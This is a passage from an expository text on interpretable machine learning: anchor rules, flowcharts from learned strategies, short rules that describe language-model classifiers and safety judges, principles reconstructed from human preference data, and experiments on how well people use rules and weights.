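A lender can avoid large trees by explaining one decision at a time. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes how to find a short rule that is enough to determine the model's decision on a particular case, almost regardless of the other facts. For a program that classified film reviews, the words "not" and "bad" in one sentence were enough to produce a positive rating.

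To find such a rule, their method makes many altered copies of the case. A rule's *precision* is the share of the copies satisfying it that get the same decision from the model as the original. Its *coverage* is the share of all copies that satisfy it. In the income and debt grid, for example, the case could be an applicant who earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and gets the loan, and the copies could be all sixteen squares.

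| Rule | Squares covered | Squares approved | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 16 | 6 | 37.5% | 100% |
| Income at least £30,000 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Debt at most £20,000 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Both conditions | 4 | 4 | 100% | 25% |

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95%, so only the last rule counts as an anchor.

The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Measuring precision means running the model on many copies, so the program focuses its tests on the leading candidate and the one most likely to beat it. It stops when there is enough evidence that the leader is better or that the difference is too small to matter. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage, in case adding conditions to the leader doesn't produce the best rule. Adding conditions can't increase coverage, so the program drops any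 candidate that already covers less than an anchor it has found. It returns the anchor with the highest coverage.

On data from the American loan site Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for a 400-tree model to predict a bad loan. One anchor for a good loan required a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. An applicant with a score of 640 learns from the first anchor why the other facts made no difference, but not whether a score of 660 would have led to approval. The Alan Turing Institute notes in its guidance on anchors that such cut-offs can also be arbitrary, because the method must first divide continuous quantities into bands.

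Most anchors apply to few other cases. Across three data sets and three kinds of model, the average anchor had a precision of 93% to almost 100% on new cases but covered only 1% to 29% of them. Several anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible cover more. For a model predicting rearrest, the average anchor covered about 5% of cases, but ten chosen this way covered about half.

Anchors work worst near the model's decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and marital status. The anchor was close to a full description of him and showed little except that almost any change would have reversed the prediction.

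Newer methods are still commonly compared with anchors, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), but anchors can be slow to compute. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) saves time by storing half-finished rules and adapting them to similar cases. For example, if the word "best" began an anchor for one review, the program can start with "nice" in another. This cut the time per explanation from 8.5 to 4.0 seconds for a random forest predicting income, and from 513 to 59 seconds for a language model. In the language-model test, the average anchor grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and its coverage fell from 10% to 9%.

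### How well people predicted with anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their own earlier method. LIME also makes altered copies of a case, but it fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, so the explanation is a list of facts, each with a positive or negative weight.

The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. They saw ten of a model's predictions, then one explanation, then a second. Before and after each explanation they took a forward simulation test, predicting the model's decisions on ten new cases. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when very confident.

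| | No explanation | One LIME | One anchor | Two LIME | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income:** cases answered | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Correct, of those answered | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 87.4% |
| Seconds per prediction | 29.8 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| **Rearrest:** cases answered | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| Correct, of those answered | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 72.9% | 95.8% |
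| Seconds per prediction | 35.7 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 24.4 | 19.2 |

People with anchors answered fewer questions, but they answered faster and were usually right when they did. Multiplying the first two rows gives the approximate share of all income cases that people predicted correctly, which was 44% with no explanation, 43% with one anchor and 61% with one LIME explanation. The anchor therefore did not help people predict more cases correctly, but it eliminated their wrong answers, which had been about 36% of the total.

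After seeing two explanations, people did better on the income task with LIME than with anchors. Both groups were wrong on about 8% of all cases, but the LIME group was right on 71% and the anchors group on 54%. On the rearrest task, the two groups were right about equally often, but the LIME group made many more mistakes. In a further task, people predicted a program's answers to questions about two photographs. When they answered, those with anchors were right 93% and 99% of the time, compared with 58% and 76% for those with LIME.

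Anchors seem most useful when a wrong prediction is much worse than none. In the study, 21 of 26 people preferred anchors, but the sample was small and the participants knew far more about models than most loan applicants do.

Weighted sums can also follow some models more closely than rules do. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares simple models fitted around single cases. On diabetes data, a linear formula scored 0.886 for fidelity (1 is perfect), an ordinary tree 0.562, and a hybrid of a tree and a neural network 0.920. The ordinary tree may have scored lower because, like the staircase, it can follow a gradual slope only in steps.

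### From a learned strategy to a flowchart

People can also use an extracted rule to make their own decisions. In 2021 Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder published AI-Interpret, a method that turns strategies from reinforcement learning into flowcharts. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward, usually by trial and error.

The method was tested on a planning game in which a monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths and collects the rewards and penalties along the way. The tree has twelve of these, all hidden at first. Before choosing a path, the player can reveal any of them for a dollar of game money each. A good strategy specifies which ones to reveal and when to stop.

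The game has more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, and it was small enough for the team to compute the best strategy exactly. A list of what to do in each state would be as hard to learn from as Thompson's chess table. AI-Interpret shortens it as follows:

1. Record the strategy's choices in 64 games.
2. Describe each choice with true-or-false statements, such as "this reward is on the highest level still hidden". The team's vocabulary produced 14,206 of them.
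3. Group choices with similar descriptions into clusters, and rank each cluster by its size and by how well a simple rule describes it.
4. Fit a tree that separates the strategy's choices from worse ones that were available. Each path through the tree that ends in "reveal it" becomes one alternative in a rule of the form "reveal it if A and B are true, or if C and D are true".
5. Accept the rule if no alternative has more than five conditions and the rule earns at least about 70% of the strategy's average score. Otherwise, discard the lowest-ranked cluster and fit again.

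The last step deliberately omits choices that are hard to describe briefly. This would be a serious fault in an explanation of how the strategy works, but it matters less in a rule that people will use instead of the strategy, because the rule only has to score well. The researchers then translated the logical statements into plain questions by hand and adjusted the wording after pilot tests.

In one version of the game, the largest rewards are at the ends of the paths. Players following its flowchart reveal the ends until they find a 48, the highest possible value, and then stop. In the second version the largest rewards come first, and in the third all levels have the same range of rewards. Three experiments with 422 people compared players with and without a flowchart. All scores below are percentages of the best strategy's average score, and those for people are medians.

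| Where the largest rewards are | Flowchart followed exactly | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the ends | 98.0% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| At the start | 94.5% | 75.8% | 81.1% |
| Same range throughout | 75.3% | 42.9% | 66.5% |

The improvement in the second row could be due to chance. Most people look at the nearest rewards first anyway, which is the right approach in that version. The flowchart captured the best strategy least well in the third version, but it helped most there because people did so badly on their own.

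A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared the flowcharts with feedback that told players after each round whether their first move was the best one. The median score was 20.1 points with a flowchart and 14.3 with feedback. Again, the flowcharts made no clear difference when the largest rewards came first.

People with a flowchart also made more of the choices it recommended, 74% against 47% in the first experiment. But the researchers paid the flowchart group for following it and the other group for scoring points, so the pay may explain some of that difference. The scores are better evidence, because the flowchart group scored higher even though only the other group was paid for points. The flowchart group could consult the flowchart throughout, so the experiments do not show whether they could have used the strategy from memory.

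## Short rules for the decisions of language models

AI-Interpret could put a strategy for the monkey game into words because its designers had supplied thousands of statements for describing each choice. An email or a film review comes with no such statements from which to build a rule. A program can generate them by checking whether the text contains particular words, but they often miss what a language model responds to.

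In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how much a points score can miss. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to sort texts into two classes, separately for each of six tasks. For each task, they then fitted a points score to the model's decisions, using the 16 most informative words. For spam text messages, the score gave the same answer as the classifier on 92.3% of new messages. For toxic comments, the two agreed on only 61.0%, and always giving the more common answer would have matched the classifier on 57.2%. The score works better for spam because spammers reuse the same vocabulary, whereas people can be abusive in almost any words.

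### Reading words inside the classifier

J-Miner, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, takes its facts from inside the classifier. A language model processes a text in layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. At the end, it converts the last list into a score for each word in its vocabulary and outputs the word with the highest score, which for these classifiers is "1" or "0". A *lens* applies the same conversion to lists from earlier layers to get a ranking of words from each. J-Miner's lens first adjusts each list for the average effect of the remaining layers, estimated from 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

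The method then has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a text and note the three top-ranked words at every position, in each of the last ten layers.
2. Turn each word into a yes/no variable. "Worse" is on for a text if it was in the top three anywhere, and off otherwise. Drop words that give the answer away, such as "toxic", and words that come on in fewer than 3% of texts.
3. Rank the variables by how much more often they come on in one of the classifier's two classes than in the other.
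4. Keep the top 16 and fit a rule to the classifier's own decisions. This can be a Boolean rule, which joins up to five variables with "and", "or" and "not", or a points score with a weight for each of the 16.

Suppose the variable "hate" is on in 70% of the comments that the classifier calls toxic and in 10% of the others, a gap of 60 points. The rule "toxic if 'hate' is on" matches the classifier on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 80% on average. This average is always 50% plus half the gap, so the top-ranked variable makes the best one-variable rule if the two classes count equally. The ranking doesn't account for overlap between variables, but the top two still had an average fidelity of 81.1% on new texts, compared with 82.1% for the best pairs found by exhaustive search.

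The table shows fidelity on new texts, 300 for spam and 600 for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Always the commoner answer | 16 words in the text | One internal variable | Boolean rule | Points score, 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
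| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of variables from one to 32 on five of the tasks, leaving out sarcasm because too few words were common enough. With 16 internal variables, the score reached 91.6%, and across all sizes internal variables beat literal words by an average of 19 points. A single internal variable (80.4%) did better than 32 words (74.6%). Sarcastic headlines remained difficult. A score with 64 variables, too long for most people to take in, matched the classifier on 82.8% of them.

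The minimum length of a points score could be proved for three tasks. To match at least 90% of the classifier's decisions on the texts used for fitting, a score needs one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality.

A rule that describes a classifier should also reproduce its mistakes. The classifiers misjudged 281 of the new texts. The 16-variable scores gave the same wrong answer on 66.2% of these, compared with 50.9% for scores based on literal words. Gao and colleagues then refitted the weights of the same variables to the correct labels, and the new scores still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes, only seven fewer. The scores therefore seem to reproduce mistakes mostly because of their variables. When a classifier misjudges a text, the words that the lens finds inside the classifier are probably misleading too.

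### What a variable called "worse" stands for

One of the test texts for sentiment was "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". It switched on the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing", though only "bad" is in the text. The lens detected "amazing" at the position of "soooo". In the points score, "amazing" counted towards a positive verdict and the other two counted against it. The total was −2.255, so the verdict was negative. The Boolean rule also gave a negative verdict, because it gives a positive one only if "bad" and "worse" are both off.

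The variable records only that "worse" ranked in the top three somewhere, and the rule's "not worse" means only that it did not, so neither shows that the classifier compared the film with something better. On average, a variable's name appeared in the text in just 9.8% of the cases where the variable came on. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scores using only those cases, average fidelity fell to 63.3%. Using only the other cases, it was 88.6%, almost the same as with all of them. In the toxicity score, "absolutely" counts as evidence of abuse alongside "hate". Some readings come from punctuation. When the team ignored every position without a letter or digit, fidelity for toxicity fell from 90.5% to 84.7%.

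The rules can match the classifier even when their variables lack readable names. On four of the tasks, a simpler lens that skips the adjustment for later layers produced 64 variables, of which only 24 were complete English words. Most of the other 40 were in other scripts, such as Arabic. J-Miner's usual lens produced 63 complete English words out of 64, but its average fidelity was slightly lower, at 89.9% against 90.8% for the simpler lens. Learned features with no names reached 91.7%.

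A further experiment shows that fidelity depends little on getting the classifier's internal states right. Gao and colleagues trained a separate, much smaller model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, and put its predictions into the same points score. It got 3.7 of the 16 wrong on average, yet fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. A second version, also trained on the classifier's verdicts, got 4.2 variables wrong and reached 93.3%. For the *Twilight* text, the first version missed "amazing" and turned on seven other variables that count against the film. The total went from −2.255 to −8.782, so the verdict was unchanged, although different variables produced it. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a rule of this kind is mechanistically faithful.

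### Deleting words

A more direct test is to change the text and see how the classifier's score changes. Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to a text's points score and deleted the words where the lens had read that variable. They predicted that if the variable had counted towards "toxic", the deletion would move the classifier's own score towards "not toxic". For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words from the same text.

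In one toxic comment, the lens output "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words moved the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13, which reversed its classification. Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the classification unchanged.

Averaged over the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction after 61% of the targeted deletions and 48% of the random ones. The difference was largest for toxicity, at 21 percentage points, and smallest for sarcasm, at 7. For film reviews, the prediction was right after only 51% of targeted deletions and 39% of random ones. The test covered only texts that met certain conditions, such as losing less than half their words. In the toxicity task, 219 of the 600 comments qualified.

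The deletions show that the rule can identify words that matter to the classifier. But removing "dark" and "shameless" turned off three other variables as well as "hate", so the deletions don't show that the classifier uses a "hate" variable. To test "hate" alone, someone would have to change that reading inside the network without changing the text.

### Rules for a language model that acts as a judge

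Developers also use language models to judge text, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) summarises such a judge in rules of the form "if this, despite that". The paper tests the method on IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard.

The method first explains single verdicts. In one example, the judge wrongly labels "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. A second language model lists considerations for and against that verdict, but these are only guesses because it has no access to the judge's workings. To check them, LIME finds the words that influenced the verdict. Here, "cut off" pushed it toward harmful, while "fish" and "cooking" pushed it toward harmless. A language model then discards any consideration that these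 words do not support. The resulting explanation is that the judge labeled the request harmful because of the cutting off of heads and the distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the sincere question.

The next stage, called GloVE, merges explanations of many verdicts into a few rules. It groups similar considerations, has a language model suggest names for each group, and uses a fact-checking program to choose the name that the most considerations imply. After several rounds, a rule might read "harmful if the user asks how to make a weapon, despite a video-game setting". On one dataset, removing the fact-checking reduced fidelity to Granite Guardian from 88% to 5%.

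Gajcin and colleagues apply such a rule only when the "if" consideration and at least one of the "despite" considerations are present. The example rule would therefore cover a question about weapons in Minecraft but not a plain request for a weapon, which would need its own rule. In ordinary English, "despite" would make the rule cover every request for a weapon, whether or not it mentions a game.

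The study compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that finds influential words and fits a decision tree to them. The table gives the fidelity of each.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
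| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE was at least as good as GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but GELPE did better on five of the seven datasets for Llama Guard. GELPE's lead on XSTest means little, because its F1 score there was 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE. F1 is close to zero when a rule finds almost none of the cases of one kind.

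The highest figures in the table are the least informative. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are collections of harmful requests, so a rule that labeled everything harmful would match a good judge almost perfectly. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, like the one about the fish, and GloVE's fidelity on it was only 74% and 60%.

Gajcin and colleagues count their rules' robustness to rewording as a strength. When they added irrelevant text around the requests in OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This robustness would help if the rules replaced the judge, but it is a fault in a description of the judge, because the judge's verdicts changed and the rules' verdicts did not change with them. If the two were about equally accurate before the text was added, as they were on the full dataset, they must have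 disagreed on roughly a third of the altered requests.

### Written principles from people's choices

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same question. These data record which answer someone preferred but usually not why. In a training method called Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, or "constitution", and a language model uses it to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's choices and looks for a list of principles that would reproduce them, so the black box it tries to explain is the people who chose.

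A language model looks at one pair of answers at a time, along with the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to all the pairs. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and keeps those with the highest scores, counted as right answers minus wrong ones. To test the list, the team has a language model use it to judge new pairs.

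This test is flawed when people's preferences are ordinary, because a language model agrees with most of them even without a list. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the choices in one dataset, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and with 66% when it had a list drawn from 65 other pairs. With 324 pairs for each stage, the figures were 34% and 61%. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, so the result depends on both the list and the model that applies it.

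Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) focus on this dependence in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. Suppose brevity favours answer A, while politeness and clear formatting favour answer B. A majority vote, which is a form of tallying, picks B. A priority rule works like take-the-best, and picks A if brevity has been the most accurate of the three. A language model can weigh the three in any way, or rely on its own preferences outside the list.

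The tests covered three datasets and six language models. With the original method, a language model that had the list reproduced 64.5% of people's choices on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A majority vote reproduced 60.7%, and the two gave the same answer only 73.4% of the time. A refined method, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones based on cases where they fail. It raised accuracy to 65.5% for the language model and 64.6% for the majority vote, and agreement between the two to 78.4%. With the refined principles, counting votes gives people a rule they can check and is only about one percentage point less accurate than using the language model.

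A language model is still needed to determine which answer each principle favours. When two models both labelled a principle as applicable to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Writing the procedure out as a decision tree would not make it easier to follow either. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree reproducing a majority vote among 31 principles needs at least 2¹⁵, or 32,768, endpoints, while a tree for a priority rule needs only 63. Small trees therefore tend to learn priority rules, even when a vote would fit the choices better.

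A list of rules can also reproduce choices while giving the wrong reasons for them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologises for not speaking the user's language and asks for the concern in English. The other is longer, and asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator preferred the second, writing that the first was "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. A rule that people prefer more detailed answers would reproduce this choice but miss the annotator's reason.

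Bell and colleagues therefore build their lists from the reasons that people write down, and add what people say they want from AI in general. They argue that choices alone rarely reveal principles about serious harms, because such harms seldom come up in ordinary conversations. People in their survey preferred the resulting list to one made by the original method, though that does not show that the new list predicts choices better. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for missing reasons by having a language model debate each choice in several personas. It reports better average predictions of people's preferences in creative writing.

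*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences between paired answers with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other, and a small network learns the features from these differences. A language model then names each feature from examples, and the team drops names that do not fit new examples well enough.

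Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average about two thirds of a black-box model's improvement over guessing, with an AUC of 0.672 against 0.766. These scores measure the numerical features, not their names, which are only summaries. But the names have some connection with people's reasons. In one dataset where people had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

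Such a list can be useful even when it predicts only moderately well. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were for toxic material. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 choices where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a model to score answers using the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% without harming its other abilities.

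### Longer answers and larger models

All these rules choose from a few labels, such as spam or not spam, harmful or harmless, and answer A or B. With more labels, J-Miner's advantage over literal words was smaller. For voice commands of seven kinds, its points score matched the classifier on 86.3% of cases, compared with 81.7% for literal words. For a set of hate-speech labels, the figures were 66.0% and 65.3%.

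The models studied are also small. Gao and colleagues tested classifiers from four model families, with at most about four billion weights, and the two judges that Gajcin and colleagues studied have five and eight billion. Leading chatbots are far larger. In Gao's tests, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3% over four tasks. Within the Qwen family, it averaged 89.9% at 0.8 billion weights, 89.3% at 2 billion and 87.7% at 4 billion, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

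The work on preferences covers long answers, and some of it uses larger models, but it predicts only which of two finished answers people will prefer. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because the numerical descriptions of text they used are unlikely to capture correctness. The features they found concern things like tone, formatting and refusals.

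None of these methods produces a rule for what a model will write. Before a short rule can describe a letter from a lender's chatbot to a loan applicant, someone has to choose a question about the letter that has few possible answers, such as whether it is a rejection.

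## What people can do with a rule once they have it

A program can measure a rule's fidelity, but finding out what a clerk or an applicant can do with the rule requires experiments with people. Most of these experiments use one or more of three tasks. Suppose the rule is to decline anyone who has missed two or more payments, or who has missed one and is using more than 90% of their credit limit.

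- Forward simulation: an applicant has one missed payment and is using 95% of the limit. What will the decision be? (Decline.)
- Verification: the lender approved this applicant. Does that follow from the rule? (No.)
- Counterfactual simulation: the applicant pays off enough debt to use only 60% of the limit. Does the decision change? (Yes, to approval.) In a harder version, the person has to find a change that would reverse the decision.

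Some experimenters count an answer as right if it follows from the rule, which tests only whether people can read and apply the rule. Others count it as right if it matches the decision of the model that the rule describes, so a person can apply the rule perfectly and still get a wrong answer when the rule is wrong about the model.

### Trust is a separate measurement

Researchers can also ask people whether they trust a system or which explanation they like best. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, warn that it may be possible to manipulate trust without changing the predictions' accuracy. They cite a 2015 study of decision support for doctors by Bussone and colleagues, which found that very detailed explanations raised trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented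 over-reliance but lowered trust.

Preferences can mislead in the same way. Most participants in the anchors study preferred anchors, even though people with two LIME explanations predicted more of the income model's decisions correctly. People may like an explanation because they understood it or just because it was quick to read.

### Alien recipes and alien medicines

Narayanan and colleagues studied which features of a rule set make it hard to use. They told participants that a computer had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat in different circumstances. A typical line recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if the weather was rainy and the alien grumpy. Participants saw the rules, the circumstances and a suggested meal, and said whether the meal fitted the rules. A second version used symptoms instead of circumstances and medicines instead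 of food, but the logic was the same. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they had to use the rules, and each question was about a different alien.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one feature at a time: the number of lines (from two to ten), the number of items in each recommendation, the number of newly defined concepts, or how often the same condition appeared. They recruited 100 people online for each of six experiments and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions.

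Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the design with forward and counterfactual simulation as well as verification. They recruited 900 people and kept 367. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
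|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more appearance of the same conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In every column, a new concept added more time than a new line. In the 2019 study, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. Repeating conditions added little time, and in the 2019 study that effect could have been due to chance.

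Both teams were surprised by the result in the fourth row, that people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a repeated phrase instead of using a defined term. For example, a lender whose rules refer several times to applicants who have missed a payment or are using more than 90% of their limit can write out that phrase each time, or define such applicants once as "stretched" and then use that word. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had suggested that abstractions like this can limit how much a person has to process at one time. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may make a rule set harder to scan, since the reader has to find the definition and then the line that uses it.

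Lenders probably don't need to avoid all names for groups of facts, because the aliens' concepts were arbitrary. In one example, "windy" meant that an alien was checking the news or coughing, so the word could only hinder readers. A physician, by contrast, already knows what "weakened defences" covers. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

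These features had much less effect on accuracy. In the 2019 study, none had a statistically clear effect. In the 2018 medicine experiments, accuracy fell slightly with more lines but rose slightly with more new concepts, perhaps because harder rules made people think more carefully. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded people who failed the practice questions, so difficulty would mainly slow people down. The remaining participants could still follow ten lines, though Michie's "human window" implies that a rule set can become too large for anyone to follow.

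The type of question affected time and accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than forward simulation questions. In the experiments on length, their odds of getting a counterfactual question right were less than a quarter of their odds in forward simulation. Verification also took 4 to 16 seconds longer than forward simulation, although participants only had to check a given answer.

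People mostly rated the rules as easier to use when they answered faster. That could mean people can judge which rules they understand. But Lage and colleagues point out that online workers effectively earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which gives them another reason to like quick questions.

### Rules against weights

A lender could show people a short table of weights instead of rules. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested which helps people more. They trained one small neural network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and another to tell better wines from worse ones. Each network used six attributes. The networks were right on 78.2% of new mushrooms and 85.0% of new wines.

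For each network, the team fitted a small decision tree and a weighted sum. To use the tree, a person answers up to two or three questions in a row, such as whether the wine's alcohol content is above 11%. To use the weighted sum, a person multiplies each attribute's value by a fixed factor, adds the results and checks whether the total is above zero. The team labelled the two outcomes only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so participants could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

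In the first study, 24 students thought aloud as they worked, and the team identified seven strategies.

| Task | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiplied the values by the factors roughly, often only for the attributes that mattered most |
| Forward | Weights | Ignored the sizes of the factors and remembered only which way each attribute pushed |
| Forward | Rules | Followed the tree from question to question |
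| Counterfactual | Weights | Worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by one attribute's factor |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Moved an influential attribute until the change felt large enough |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Pushed one attribute across a cut-off, usually the first or last on the path |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeated a change they had made on an earlier case |

One student needed to bring a mushroom's total down by 290. The factor for height was 90, so the student divided 290 by 90, got a little over three and decided to reduce the height by 4. None of the students used this method when the factors were hidden. Among the students who had to remember a tree, one used 0.56 as a cut-off instead of the correct 0.72, and another could not always recall which attribute came next.

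The second study had 340 online participants, after the team excluded another 300 who failed a comprehension test. Some participants saw rules, some saw weights, and some saw one or the other at random on each trial. Each person predicted the network's decision 40 times and then tried to reverse its decision on 40 cases by changing one attribute. The explanation was visible on some trials and hidden on others. Together, they completed more than 27,000 trials.

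The team chose cases on which each explanation matched the network 90% of the time. Anyone who followed the explanation exactly would therefore have made 90% of the forward predictions correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the network's decisions, while people who could see the weights predicted 65.6%. On the wine data, people who could see the weights did better, but the difference was clear only when the explanation was hidden (72.3% against 63.9%). Even when people could see a tree of at most three questions, they scored 11 percentage points lower than the tree would have on mushrooms and 15 points lower on wine. There was no clear difference between the simpler and more complex versions of the explanation.

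Hiding the tree lowered accuracy to 63.9% on both data sets, while hiding the weights made no clear difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people absorb weights more easily. This would make sense if many people used the second strategy in the table, since "more alcohol means Type 2" is easier to remember than a sequence of attributes and cut-offs. Players of the monkey game might therefore have done worse if they couldn't see the flowchart.

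But participants saw the network's actual decision after every forward prediction, and every group received some explanations. Some of their accuracy on trials with a hidden explanation may therefore come from this feedback rather than from what they remembered of the weights or the tree.

The team gives two reasons why rules did better on mushrooms. First, the relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, meaning that attributes push the result less steadily in one direction, and a tree can follow such patterns better than a weighted sum. Second, the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree. With only two data sets, it is hard to say how much each reason contributed.

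### Why changing a decision was so hard

The counterfactual scores were much lower. On wine, people with weights reversed the network's decision 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people with rules. On mushrooms, the groups did not clearly differ. People had to reason backwards from a decision to a change, and they received no feedback in this part of the study.

The explanation probably caused some of the failures. The team built a computer model of the participants that chooses among the seven strategies by weighing likely success against time, and fitted it to each person's answers. It reproduced the groups' forward accuracy with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points and their counterfactual accuracy with an error of 5.5 points. When simulated participants could see the wine tree and moved an attribute across one of its cut-offs, they reversed the tree's decision 61% of the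 time but the network's 33% of the time.

A tree can match a network on 90% of cases and still put the boundary between the two decisions in the wrong place. Suppose a lender's tree declines anyone using more than 75% of their credit limit. An applicant at 80% pays off enough to reach 74%, which is below the tree's cut-off, but the network would still decline this applicant at anything above 60%. Human participants given rules tended to make small changes, probably because they remembered exact cut-offs and the instructions told them to change as little as possible. Larger changes worked better in the simulations.

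The simulations also suggest that the best way to use an explanation depends on the data. Rough arithmetic with the weights was right 63% of the time on the mushroom data but only 48% on the wine data, where the numbers were harder to add up. Remembering the direction of each attribute was right 53% of the time on mushrooms and 73% on wine. With rules, the simulated participants repeated an earlier change on about 43% of counterfactual trials. This strategy was fast but the least accurate.

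### Earlier comparisons disagree

Earlier studies also gave mixed results on whether rules or weights help people more. Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors made people's predictions more precise. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, a broader comparison by Hase and Bansal (2020) found that LIME's weights helped people simulate a model better than rules did. Hase and Bansal found that neither had a clear advantage for counterfactual questions, while a study in which people edited texts found some benefit from weights. A large study by Slack and colleagues (2019) found decision trees easier to use than logistic regression.

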